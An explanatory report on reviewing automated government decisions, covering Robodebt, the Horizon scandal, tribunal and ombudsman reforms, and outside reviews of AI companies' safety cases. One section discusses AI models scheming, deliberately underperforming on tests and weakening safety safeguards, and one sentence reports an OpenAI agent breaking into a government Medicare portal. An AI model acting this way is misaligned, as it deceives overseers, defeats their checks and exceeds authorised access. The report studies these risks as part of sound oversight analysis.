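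### The workload of checking every decision

Robodebt's software opened up to 20,000 cases a week. If each case had led to a decision and an officer had spent ten minutes checking it, the work would have taken about 3,330 hours a week, enough to occupy 89 full-time officers working 37.5 hours each. The table uses illustrative tasks to show how the number changes with the length of the check.

| Time per decision | What an officer might do | Hours a week | Full-time officers |
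|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Read the file and telephone the person | 20,000 | 533 |
| 10 minutes | Compare the calculation with the evidence on file | 3,333 | 89 |
| 2 minutes | Read a summary | 667 | 18 |
| 30 seconds | Open the case and approve it | 167 | 5 |

These figures leave out holidays, training and time spent waiting for records. Even ten minutes would not be enough to obtain an employer's payroll data, which was the evidence most likely to reveal a false debt. Ten officers would have 68 seconds for each decision. At 30 seconds each, one officer would approve 900 decisions a day and do little more than sign them.

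The time needed to refuse a decision also matters. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how review could fail with Avola, a tool that advises benefits caseworkers. A caseworker who is short of time may have to write a report to justify departing from the tool's advice, and quality staff then check the justification. Suppose that approval takes one minute and refusal takes 20. An officer who refuses one case in ten will average 2.9 minutes per case, nearly three times as long as a colleague who approves everything. If managers count completed cases, the colleague will look more productive.

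Reviewers can get worse the longer they spend approving a machine's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying attention to them. They also argue that people lose the skills they need for oversight when a machine does the work. Much of their evidence comes from programmers and other users of AI tools, but a benefits officer who no longer calculates entitlements could also lose the ability to spot a wrong one.

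An agency can avoid this by checking fewer decisions and checking each one properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. The 89 officers in the example could spend an hour on each of 3,333 decisions a week, or one in six. The agency would still need to sample the others to find errors it had not expected.

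### When a human step counts in law

A quick signature may not satisfy a law that requires human involvement. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

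The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, because an organisation could add a token reviewer and claim that the article no longer applied. Green quotes two regulators that tried to close it. European data protection authorities said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK Information Commissioner's Office said that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because someone has rubber-stamped it. According to these regulators, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and consider all the relevant information.

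The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused credit to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not be required to.

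The same reasoning could apply to a welfare agency whose officers almost always approve the software's figure. The calculation might then count as the decision, even if an officer's name is on the notice. But *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company gave to another, and it did not settle how closely officers must follow their own agency's software before its output counts as the decision. A government can also rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

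Article 22 also addresses how a decision is made, and a person can take a real part in making a wrong one. A Michigan investigator who studied a file for an hour and then averaged the wages would have been meaningfully involved, but the finding would still have been unsound.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges disagreed with software that assessed defendants' risk, they often did so to detain people it had recommended for release. Explaining how an algorithm works can make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

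His second objection, which follows from the first, is that officials may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject if they believe a reviewer will catch its errors. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame can fall on frontline staff who had no say in its design. Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing because they could still depart from it. He thinks an algorithm that needs frequent correction should be improved or abandoned.

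Robodebt partly supports him, because DHS kept averaging after it brought staff back into the process in 2017.

Later evidence is less one-sided. Grimon and Mills's trial is a clear case of officials using their discretion well. Green himself mentioned an evaluation of another child protection tool, in Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Experts doing familiar work also show weaker automation bias, which suggests that some of the older experiments exaggerated the problem.

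These results do not refute his proposal to require evidence before relying on a reviewer. An agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, show that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting. A trial like Grimon and Mills's would provide some of that evidence. The proposal's weak point is that the agency writes the justification, and cabinet ministers had accepted DHS's false statement that Robodebt needed no legislation. Publishing the justification might have helped, since outside lawyers could have asked about averaging before the first letter went out.

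### Conditions for useful review

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework based on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. Reviewers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it, as well as suitable tools, adequate time and clear responsibilities. If they are given responsibility without the power to prevent harm, the organisation has only an illusion of control.

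Reviewers need separate evidence as much as they need time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had to judge a language model's answers to hard questions outside their expertise. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In the first study, 192 people recruited online knew the model was usually right, and its accuracy was 75 per cent. Half of them read arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with the model. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did when the model was wrong.

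In the second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online, and some also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and found that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not.

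A welfare officer can get information the software never had from a payslip or a conversation with the recipient. An officer who sees only the software's summary has little basis for disagreeing with it. To limit confirmation bias, an agency could also ask the officer to work out the recipient's income from the other evidence before showing the software's figure.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a result, which Australia's aged-care assessors lost in 2025. Authority over individual cases is not enough if the rule used to decide them is wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish between correcting individual outputs as they appear, monitoring many outputs to redesign the system, and enforcing legal obligations.

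Without feedback, officers cannot learn which errors they miss. An agency could tell them when a tribunal overturns a decision they approved, and explain why. It could also add files with known errors to their ordinary work. If officers approved 60 out of 100 such files, the agency would know its review caught only 40 per cent of errors of that kind. The errors would have to include mistaken rules as well as wrong sums, and someone outside the review team would have to establish the right answers.

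*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing whether people at AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code, understand the work they approve. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without help from AI. Together they would need a deep understanding of its design, behaviour and development, and good familiarity with its main results. They would not have to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what is generally known in the industry. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they fixed the problem, and after repeated failures the whole unit could lose its permission to release products.

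Nobody has yet shown that these audits reduce errors. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully if they know they may have to explain their work, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

A welfare agency could adapt the idea by asking the staff responsible for a system to explain a randomly chosen decision, from the data to the section of the Act that authorises it. DEWR's policy staff and lawyers would have struggled to explain who had exercised the new discretion if an auditor had questioned them together about one payment cancelled after the 2022 amendment. The same audit might not have stopped Robodebt, because the officials in charge could have explained averaging, and the auditor would have had to know the Social Security Act well enough to reject their explanation.

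## What makes a reviewer independent

The tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman were both legally separate from DHS. But DHS kept the public from seeing the tribunal's rulings against averaging, and DHS and DSS supplied most of the Ombudsman's facts. A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others, so it helps to test each kind of independence separately.

### Six tests

Whoever appoints and pays a reviewer can weaken it without interfering in any particular case. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the royal commission, ministers accused the previous government of defunding the Administrative Review Council and trying to abolish the privacy regulator. They were criticising political opponents, but the royal commission also found that the council had lost its funding.

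A reviewer also needs facts that the agency has not selected. In practice, this means being able to get records directly, rather than relying on the people whose work is under review to say what records exist and hand them over.

The third test is whether the reviewer uses a different method or model. An agency can measure this by giving the original system and the reviewer the same files with known errors and counting the errors that both miss.

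The reviewer must also be allowed to question the rule itself, not only whether staff or software followed it.

The last two tests are whether the reviewer can publish its findings over the agency's objection and whether it can stop the system while the dispute is unresolved. The table applies all six tests to four kinds of reviewer. The answers for the consultant and the automated reviewer describe typical arrangements, which a contract or a law could change.

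| Test | Tribunal under Robodebt | Ombudsman under Robodebt | Consultant hired by the agency | Automated reviewer run by the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | The government | The government | The agency | The agency |
| Who supplies its facts? | The applicant and DHS | Mostly DHS and DSS | Mostly the agency | The agency |
| Does it use a different method? | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only if designed to |
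| May it question the rule? | Yes | Yes, but he left legality out of his report | If the contract allows | Only if instructed to |
| Can it publish? | Not at the first tier | Yes | Usually only if the agency agrees | No |
| Can it stop the system? | No, only change one decision | No, only recommend | No | Only if the agency lets it |

None of the four reviewers could stop a system against the agency's wishes. The Ombudsman passed more of the tests than the tribunal's first tier did, but he accepted averaging while many tribunal members rejected it. The tests therefore show what a reviewer is able to do but don't predict whether it will do it. Who pays for a review doesn't determine its findings either. Deloitte rated the TCF "not effective" even though the department it was reporting to was paying for the review.

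The automated reviewer is the least independent, mainly because the agency runs it. If the Ombudsman ran the same program, the agency could not switch it off, rewrite its instructions or suppress its results, though the program would still depend on the agency's data.

### Changes to the tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, can publish anonymised reasons for important decisions even when it heard the case in private. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had recommended publishing first-tier social security decisions that reached significant legal conclusions or had policy implications.

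According to Carney, the tribunal had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier social security decisions by the end of July 2025. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June, so it published roughly 2 per cent. That may be enough if it chooses the right ones, since a single published ruling against averaging could have helped thousands of people. But second-tier social security hearings, which used to be public, are now closed, so publication depends more than before on the tribunal's choice.

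DHS can no longer keep a legal question away from senior members by declining to appeal. The president can send a case to a new guidance and appeals panel if the case raises "an issue of significance to administrative decision-making" and the referral is in the interests of justice. A party can also ask the president to refer a case because it raises such an issue or because the first decision contained an error of fact or law that materially affected the result. Other members, except judges, must "have regard" to the panel's rulings. They don't have to follow them, but under Robodebt members often did not even know what their colleagues had decided.

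The president must also report systemic problems found in the tribunal's cases to the relevant ministers and agencies and to the Administrative Review Council, which the government revived in 2024. After a referral, an agency has three months to tell the council what it has done. The council must include the referrals and the agencies' replies in its annual report, and it can hold its own inquiry into a systemic problem. In 2026 it completed a statement on how agencies should carry out court and tribunal decisions.

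If these rules had applied in March 2017, the tribunal could have published Carney's ruling against averaging and sent the issue to a panel. DHS would have had to explain to the council what it was doing about the problem, though the rules would not have required it to stop.

### The duty to assist the Ombudsman

A 2025 law requires agency heads and staff to assist the Ombudsman with investigations, and gives him more power to obtain agency records. It follows a royal commission's recommendation of a duty to use "best endeavours" to help. The commission also wanted each agency's legal division to oversee its responses, and the Ombudsman to keep a log of his communications with the agency.

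The duty to assist addresses what happened in January 2017, when DSS officials met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention the 2014 advice against averaging. Officials could no longer justify such silence by saying they had answered the questions asked. A log would have made it easier to compare the department's successive explanations.

But the Ombudsman eventually obtained the 2014 advice and still left the legality of averaging out of his report. Carney therefore doubts that wider powers will be enough if the office does not use them. The office's recent work is more encouraging. In August 2023 it reported on the lawfulness of income apportionment, and two years later it found that the TCF had cancelled payments unlawfully. It did the first investigation without the new powers, which suggests that it had also become more willing to question legality.

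### The income apportionment case

The first systemic issue that the tribunal's president referred to the council concerned income apportionment. An employer's pay period often does not match a benefit fortnight. If a payslip covers 1 to 14 March and one benefit fortnight ends on 5 March, for example, the agency has to decide how much of the pay belongs to each fortnight. Carney reports that Services Australia's computer systems misapplied the law on this and produced at least 100,000 incorrect payments, some too high and some too low. Errors that could be small in a single fortnight built up over long periods.

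A panel of three senior members of the old tribunal, led by its president, Emilios Kyrou, ruled on the issue in 2024. The government suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably quickly. In December 2024 Kyrou, now president of the new tribunal, sent the council its first notice of a systemic issue. On 31 March 2025, the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

The Full Federal Court, with one judge dissenting, then disagreed with the tribunal panel about the correct legal basis for fixing the errors, and in 2026 the High Court dismissed an appeal. It held that if the agency knows when a person received income but cannot establish when they earned it, the income counts in the fortnight when they received it. Meanwhile, parliament passed a retrospective law in 2025 and the government set up a compensation scheme, which Carney calls arbitrary.

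The case shows that the tribunal can now identify a systemic error and refer it, which Carney considers a clear success. It provides much less evidence about the council, which did not investigate, or about the guidance and appeals panel, because a panel of the old tribunal heard the case. The Ombudsman had also reported on the problem the year before the ruling, so the tribunal was not the only source of warning.

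The disagreement between the tribunal and the courts is a reason to be cautious about letting a reviewer stop a system permanently. A reviewer may be right that an agency is breaking the law but wrong about what the law requires instead. A temporary halt to debt recovery, followed by a quick appeal, limits the damage from both the agency's mistakes and the reviewer's. Halting benefit payments would be much more dangerous, because people need the money during the appeal.

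According to Carney, the British government refused to change Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age, after similar rulings about the timing of earnings. It argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

### Carney's stress test

Carney tests the reforms by imagining two new schemes. One is legal but otherwise the same as Robodebt. The other uses a sophisticated machine learning or language model, with similar promised savings. He asks whether people would discover the automation, whether they could get a decision reviewed, whether one successful review would lead to action for everyone else, and whether the government would then fix the problem.

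He finds that people might learn that software had made the decision but not how the software worked. The government could still keep the details in cabinet documents, because it refused the royal commission's proposal to end those documents' automatic exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The government would find it harder to manipulate review than before, but people still have to go through an internal review first. Parliament has not widened the legal meaning of a "decision". The tribunal's referral powers improve the chance of wider action, but nothing guarantees that an agency will meet the three-month deadline or correct the error.

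Carney emphasizes how rarely people seek outside review, citing his estimate that only one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. This low rate matters a great deal if each ruling helps only one person, but less if one ruling can trigger a referral. If a new scheme made 5,000 wrong decisions a week and the same proportion reached review, the tribunal would receive two or three cases a week, which should be enough for an alert member to notice the pattern.

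Delay would remain a serious problem. Internal review can take up to the seven weeks the agency allows, the tribunal might take another 12 to decide the first case and refer it, and the agency then has 13 weeks to report what it has done. If each step takes that long, the scheme will have made 160,000 wrong decisions before the report is due. The tribunal's 12 weeks are an assumption, and a second appeal or a court case would add more time.

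The tribunal also has to receive a case that exposes the problem. It did not detect or refer the TCF's unlawful cancellations, which outside lawyers noticed first.

Carney also objects that the reforms do not change the reasons for introducing such schemes. He cites the political researcher Jacob Priergaard, who points out that an agency that delivers welfare but does not set policy can find budget savings mainly through cheaper services and stricter compliance. A more independent tribunal would not remove the pressure to find savings and could only shorten the time a bad response to it went unchecked.

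### A body to audit automated decisions

An auditor that can choose which systems to inspect does not have to wait for someone to appeal. In Recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme said the government should consider creating such a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power "to monitor and audit" automated decision-making. It would check a system's technical aspects, its fairness, whether it avoids bias, and how easily clients can use it.

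The recommendation does not mention a power to stop a system. It also does not list legality among the subjects to audit, although Robodebt's central flaw was legal. An audit of fairness would probably have exposed averaging anyway, but it might have missed the TCF's problem, which was that the software kept following a rule that parliament had changed. A law creating the body should therefore require it to compare the software's rules with the legislation.

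Carney prefers a stronger model, proposed by Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, in which a body would monitor systems continually and review individual cases on application or, in high-profile matters, automatically. Carney wants this body to have enforcement powers. He also warns against using the risk of each individual decision to decide how closely to supervise a welfare system. The apportionment errors would have looked minor by that measure, because most of the harm came from repeating a small mistake many times.

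In November 2023 the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations. It counted the proposal on cabinet documents as a closing observation, not a 57th recommendation. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, "in principle" meant that the government supported a recommendation's objective but had found another way to achieve it or needed to consider it further. The government also promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

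Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024, spoke to 46 organisations and received more than 40 formal submissions. Carney criticises the paper for overlooking monitoring and enforcement. In July 2026 ministers again promised a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, lists the promise alongside plans on privacy, workplace safety and consumer protection, and welcomes the renewed interest but questions whether the plans are coherent. Carney, whose article covers events up to August 2026, found no further action on an audit body.

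In November 2026 the government announced that it would create a different regulator, one for AI safety. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into a website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reports that the regulator would enforce standards in law for all companies that develop the most advanced AI models and want to operate in Australia. A rapid review of the incident made 18 recommendations. They include a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

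As announced, this regulator would not do the job described in Recommendation 17.2, because its standards apply to companies, not government agencies. Robodebt did not use a frontier model, and neither does the TCF's penalty software. If an agency built a reviewer on a frontier model, the regulator might oversee the company that supplied the model, but nobody would necessarily check whether the agency had given the reviewer the right rule.

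The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2026, does not fill the gap either. It has begun testing frontier models and liaises with departments about their use of AI, but Carney considers its enforcement powers unclear. The government could extend the new regulator's remit to federal agencies when drafting the legislation. The regulator would then need independence from the ministers whose programs it inspected, and staff who understood welfare law.

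### Outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims

AI companies also write assessments of their own systems and sometimes let outsiders check them. One kind of assessment is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

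DeepMind argued that a model could cause such harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had enough situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published material. They set out to show that the system was not safe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. They also examined some questions separately before discussing them, to avoid influencing one another too early.

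They found problems in both parts. In the safety case, DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", described the system in enough detail or explained who inside Google would use it. The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

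The reviewers cited ordinary mistakes to dispute the idea that causing severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated US$2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than US$460 million after installing faulty code. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls below the reviewers' own US$1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike crash still shows that someone with access to an important system can cause great damage without hiding anything.

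Barrett and colleagues also described one way oversight could become circular. A model used in a company's safety work might weaken the safeguards, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much. A later model could then exploit the weakness, and its safety case would depend partly on the damaged safeguards. An agency would face a similar problem if it used one version of an automated reviewer to write the tests for the next.

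The research organisation METR has had more access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, read an internal version of the report and examined the company's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

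The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the published report would have formed too favourable a view. The Ombudsman was in a similar position before he asked DSS for its earlier legal advice.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. METR says the company's feedback led to minor changes but changed no conclusions. The terms were better the following month for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.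 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) had used another safeguard in May, when it published both the original and updated versions of a review, with an appendix explaining the differences. An agency could do the same with little effort. If the Ombudsman had published his 2017 draft beside the final report, readers could have seen what DHS's suggestions had changed.

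Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which the company's own model reviews its case that its models are safe. The model resembles an agency's automated reviewer and does poorly on the same tests of independence. Its review may still be useful for finding mistakes, but it cannot replace a reviewer the company does not control.

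### Whether outsiders know enough

Agencies and companies can object that independent reviewers lack the expertise and access to judge a complicated system. The objection about access is partly circular, because the organisation being reviewed often decides what outsiders can see. Neither Peter Hanks, the experienced barrister in the two Federal Court challenges to Robodebt, nor the solicitors at Victoria Legal Aid could find out exactly how the scheme worked, which Carney attributes to government secrecy.

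Poor access wastes outsiders' time. Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct analyses of the system and its risks that DeepMind may already have had. They suggest that if a company must keep evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Governments can go further by giving reviewers a legal right to the records. Carney thinks that if a software supplier will not allow this, the government should build its own system, even if that costs more.

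Close access creates another danger when it depends on the consent of the company under review. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company equipment and workspace. The company would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The arrangement gives METR better information and more freedom to publish, but Anthropic could end it.

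In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this makes METR too weak to act as a check. He adds that METR has too few staff and quotes its disclosure that some of them have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But a bank cannot withdraw a supervisor's authority, and METR has no equivalent legal power. Gyges's criticism applies to METR's ability to force a change. It does not show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic on important points in its reviews.

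AI safety reviewers also lack agreed standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that people outside the chosen review team can judge it too. Reviewing welfare decisions is easier in this respect, because legislation supplies a standard and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

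A reviewer also needs expertise beyond software. Tribunal members rejected averaging without seeing Robodebt's code, because they understood what evidence could prove a debt. But the Ombudsman relied on Deloitte for his comments on the TCF's software, so an audit body would need both lawyers and engineers.

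## Who must verify an automated decision, and how

Tribunals, ombudsmen and auditors examine decisions after an agency has made them. A duty to verify requires the agency itself to establish that a decision, or the system that makes it, is correct before relying on it. The duty extends an old legal rule about the burden of proof.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question, and it normally falls on the party making the claim. If an agency claims that someone owes $2,000 and nobody can establish what the person earned, the claim should fail.

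There are practical reasons to place the burden of proof on the agency. It chooses whether to pursue a debt, and it has staff, records and legal powers that the alleged debtor lacks. Someone who has lost old payslips may be unable to disprove even a baseless claim. If the burden lay on the alleged debtor, an agency could create enforceable debts just by sending letters.

Australian tribunals apply the burden of proof less formally than courts do. In *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), the Federal Court held that neither side in a social security appeal carries a legal burden of proof. But the tribunal must be satisfied of the facts that justify the decision, so an agency that wants to cancel a pension will usually lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

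Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by leaving people to disprove DHS's average of their income. If they did not reply, DHS raised a debt anyway, even though silence is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Carney counts this reversal among the scheme's legal faults, along with the averaging itself. He adds that DHS failed to apply the correct standard of proof. It had no probative evidence (evidence that could tend to prove the debts), so its decisions were legally irrational.

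Recipients know their own earnings and have a legal duty to declare them, so DHS could justifiably ask them for payslips, and parliament can penalise people who refuse. But this did not entitle DHS to invent the missing figures, especially when it could have required the employer to produce payroll records. People applying for a benefit, by contrast, normally have to show that they qualify. An agency that refuses a claim automatically must still make sure that its software took into account the evidence the applicant sent.

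### The English presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption helped the Post Office prosecute hundreds of its branch managers, known as sub-postmasters, using figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon.

The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It thought that the requirement was impractical for complex systems and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data. Parliament did so in 1999, and the courts returned to the older presumption.

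A defendant can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the system was reliable. This is reasonable if both sides can examine the system. But a sub-postmaster could see only that Horizon showed a shortfall at the branch. Fujitsu, Horizon's developer, kept the records of the system's known errors.

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999 and prosecuted about 700 people over the next 16 years. One of them, Seema Misra, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon was unreliable, and her lawyers asked for more records. The judges refused to halt the case over the missing material. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

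In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a proven loss and expecting the defendant to disprove it. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

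The presumption allowed the Post Office to go to court without first establishing that its accounts were right. It does not explain the whole scandal, because the Post Office also failed to disclose problems it knew about, and many defendants pleaded guilty.

Despite the scandal, the presumption still applied in criminal cases in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it. The ministry also asked how to distinguish complex systems like Horizon from everyday digital evidence such as text messages. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had earlier proposed a compromise. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known faults and audits, and would have to prove the system reliable only if these raised a doubt.

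Australia's federal Evidence Act contains a similar presumption about machines that ordinarily produce a given result, but it would not have established that Robodebt's debts were valid. The software averaged people's incomes as its designers intended, and showing that a computer works properly does not prove that its rule is lawful or its result correct.

### Duties in force and proposed

No Australian statute yet sets out how federal agencies in general must verify automated decisions. The table compares the closest Australian measures with Canadian and European rules.

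| Measure | Who must check or disclose what | When, and with what evidence | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal commission's Recommendation 17.1 (2023) | Agencies would publish their rules so that outside experts could check them | Wherever agencies automate decisions; no set tests | Not specified |
| Australian privacy rule | Agencies and companies disclose their use of programs; nobody has to check the decisions | From 10 December 2026; a statement in the privacy policy | Notices and financial penalties |
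| Australian federal framework | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Kate Chaney's bill | Agencies assess risks, and the Ombudsman audits | Before automation; a risk assessment | Ombudsman's review |
| Canada's directive | The official responsible for a program assesses and tests the system | Before launch and after changes; published assessment, test results | Corrective measures inside the government |
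| EU AI Act, benefit decisions | The supplier assesses the system, and the agency monitors its use | From 2 December 2027; technical documents, logs | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines |

In Recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It also recommended that, where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Publishing the business rules would have revealed the averaging to people like Carney. But the agency would not have had to check anything, and outsiders would have had to find the time to check the rules.

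The word "consider" also made the recommendation easy to accept. The government "accepted" consideration of a framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but this did not commit it to passing one. Two years after the royal commission reported, the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) still described the department as considering the development of a framework.

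The government went a little further in a joint statement by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates to 20 July 2026. They promised to draw up a framework with better rules for automated decisions in federal agencies and gave the job to the Attorney-General, but set out no duties, deadlines or penalties. An opinion article written shortly before, Pearls and Irritations' *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, had complained that the government's AI plans gave people no right to know about an automated decision or to contest it, and the July statement did not create either right.

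For now, agencies work under general administrative law and two weaker instruments. Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, points out in the policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that the Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions, first issued in 2007 and updated in 2025, is voluntary. The government's policy on responsible use of AI is mandatory, but it has no statutory force and does not cover software that only follows fixed rules, so it would not have covered Robodebt. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, from a Senate inquiry into AI, notes that automated decision-making existed before AI.

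#### The privacy rule

From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) sets out three conditions. The organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must be reasonably expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The program must also use personal information about that person.

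If all three conditions hold, the policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help people make. The regulator gives the example of a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. If the score is a key factor in deciding whom to call back first, the organisation must disclose it. The rule does not cover a spreadsheet that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth. In May, the regulator was less sure whether the rule covers an agency whose staff make the final decision after a chatbot has summarised the file and recommended an outcome, and it asked for comments. It published guidance on the rule in September, in OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

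The rule should make automation easier to discover. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17 per cent) disclosed in their published information that they did so. Outside sources suggested that another two probably did, and the reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 did. A summary on Kate Chaney MP's website, *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), mistakenly describes all 23 as using automation.

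But disclosing the use of automation does not verify the decisions. DHS could have complied with the rule by stating that it used tax office data and a computer program to identify overpayments. Readers would not have learned that the program averaged incomes or that the law did not allow this. The regulator notes that the rule creates no right to contest a decision and no obligation to notify the people affected. The rule also excludes commercially confidential information.

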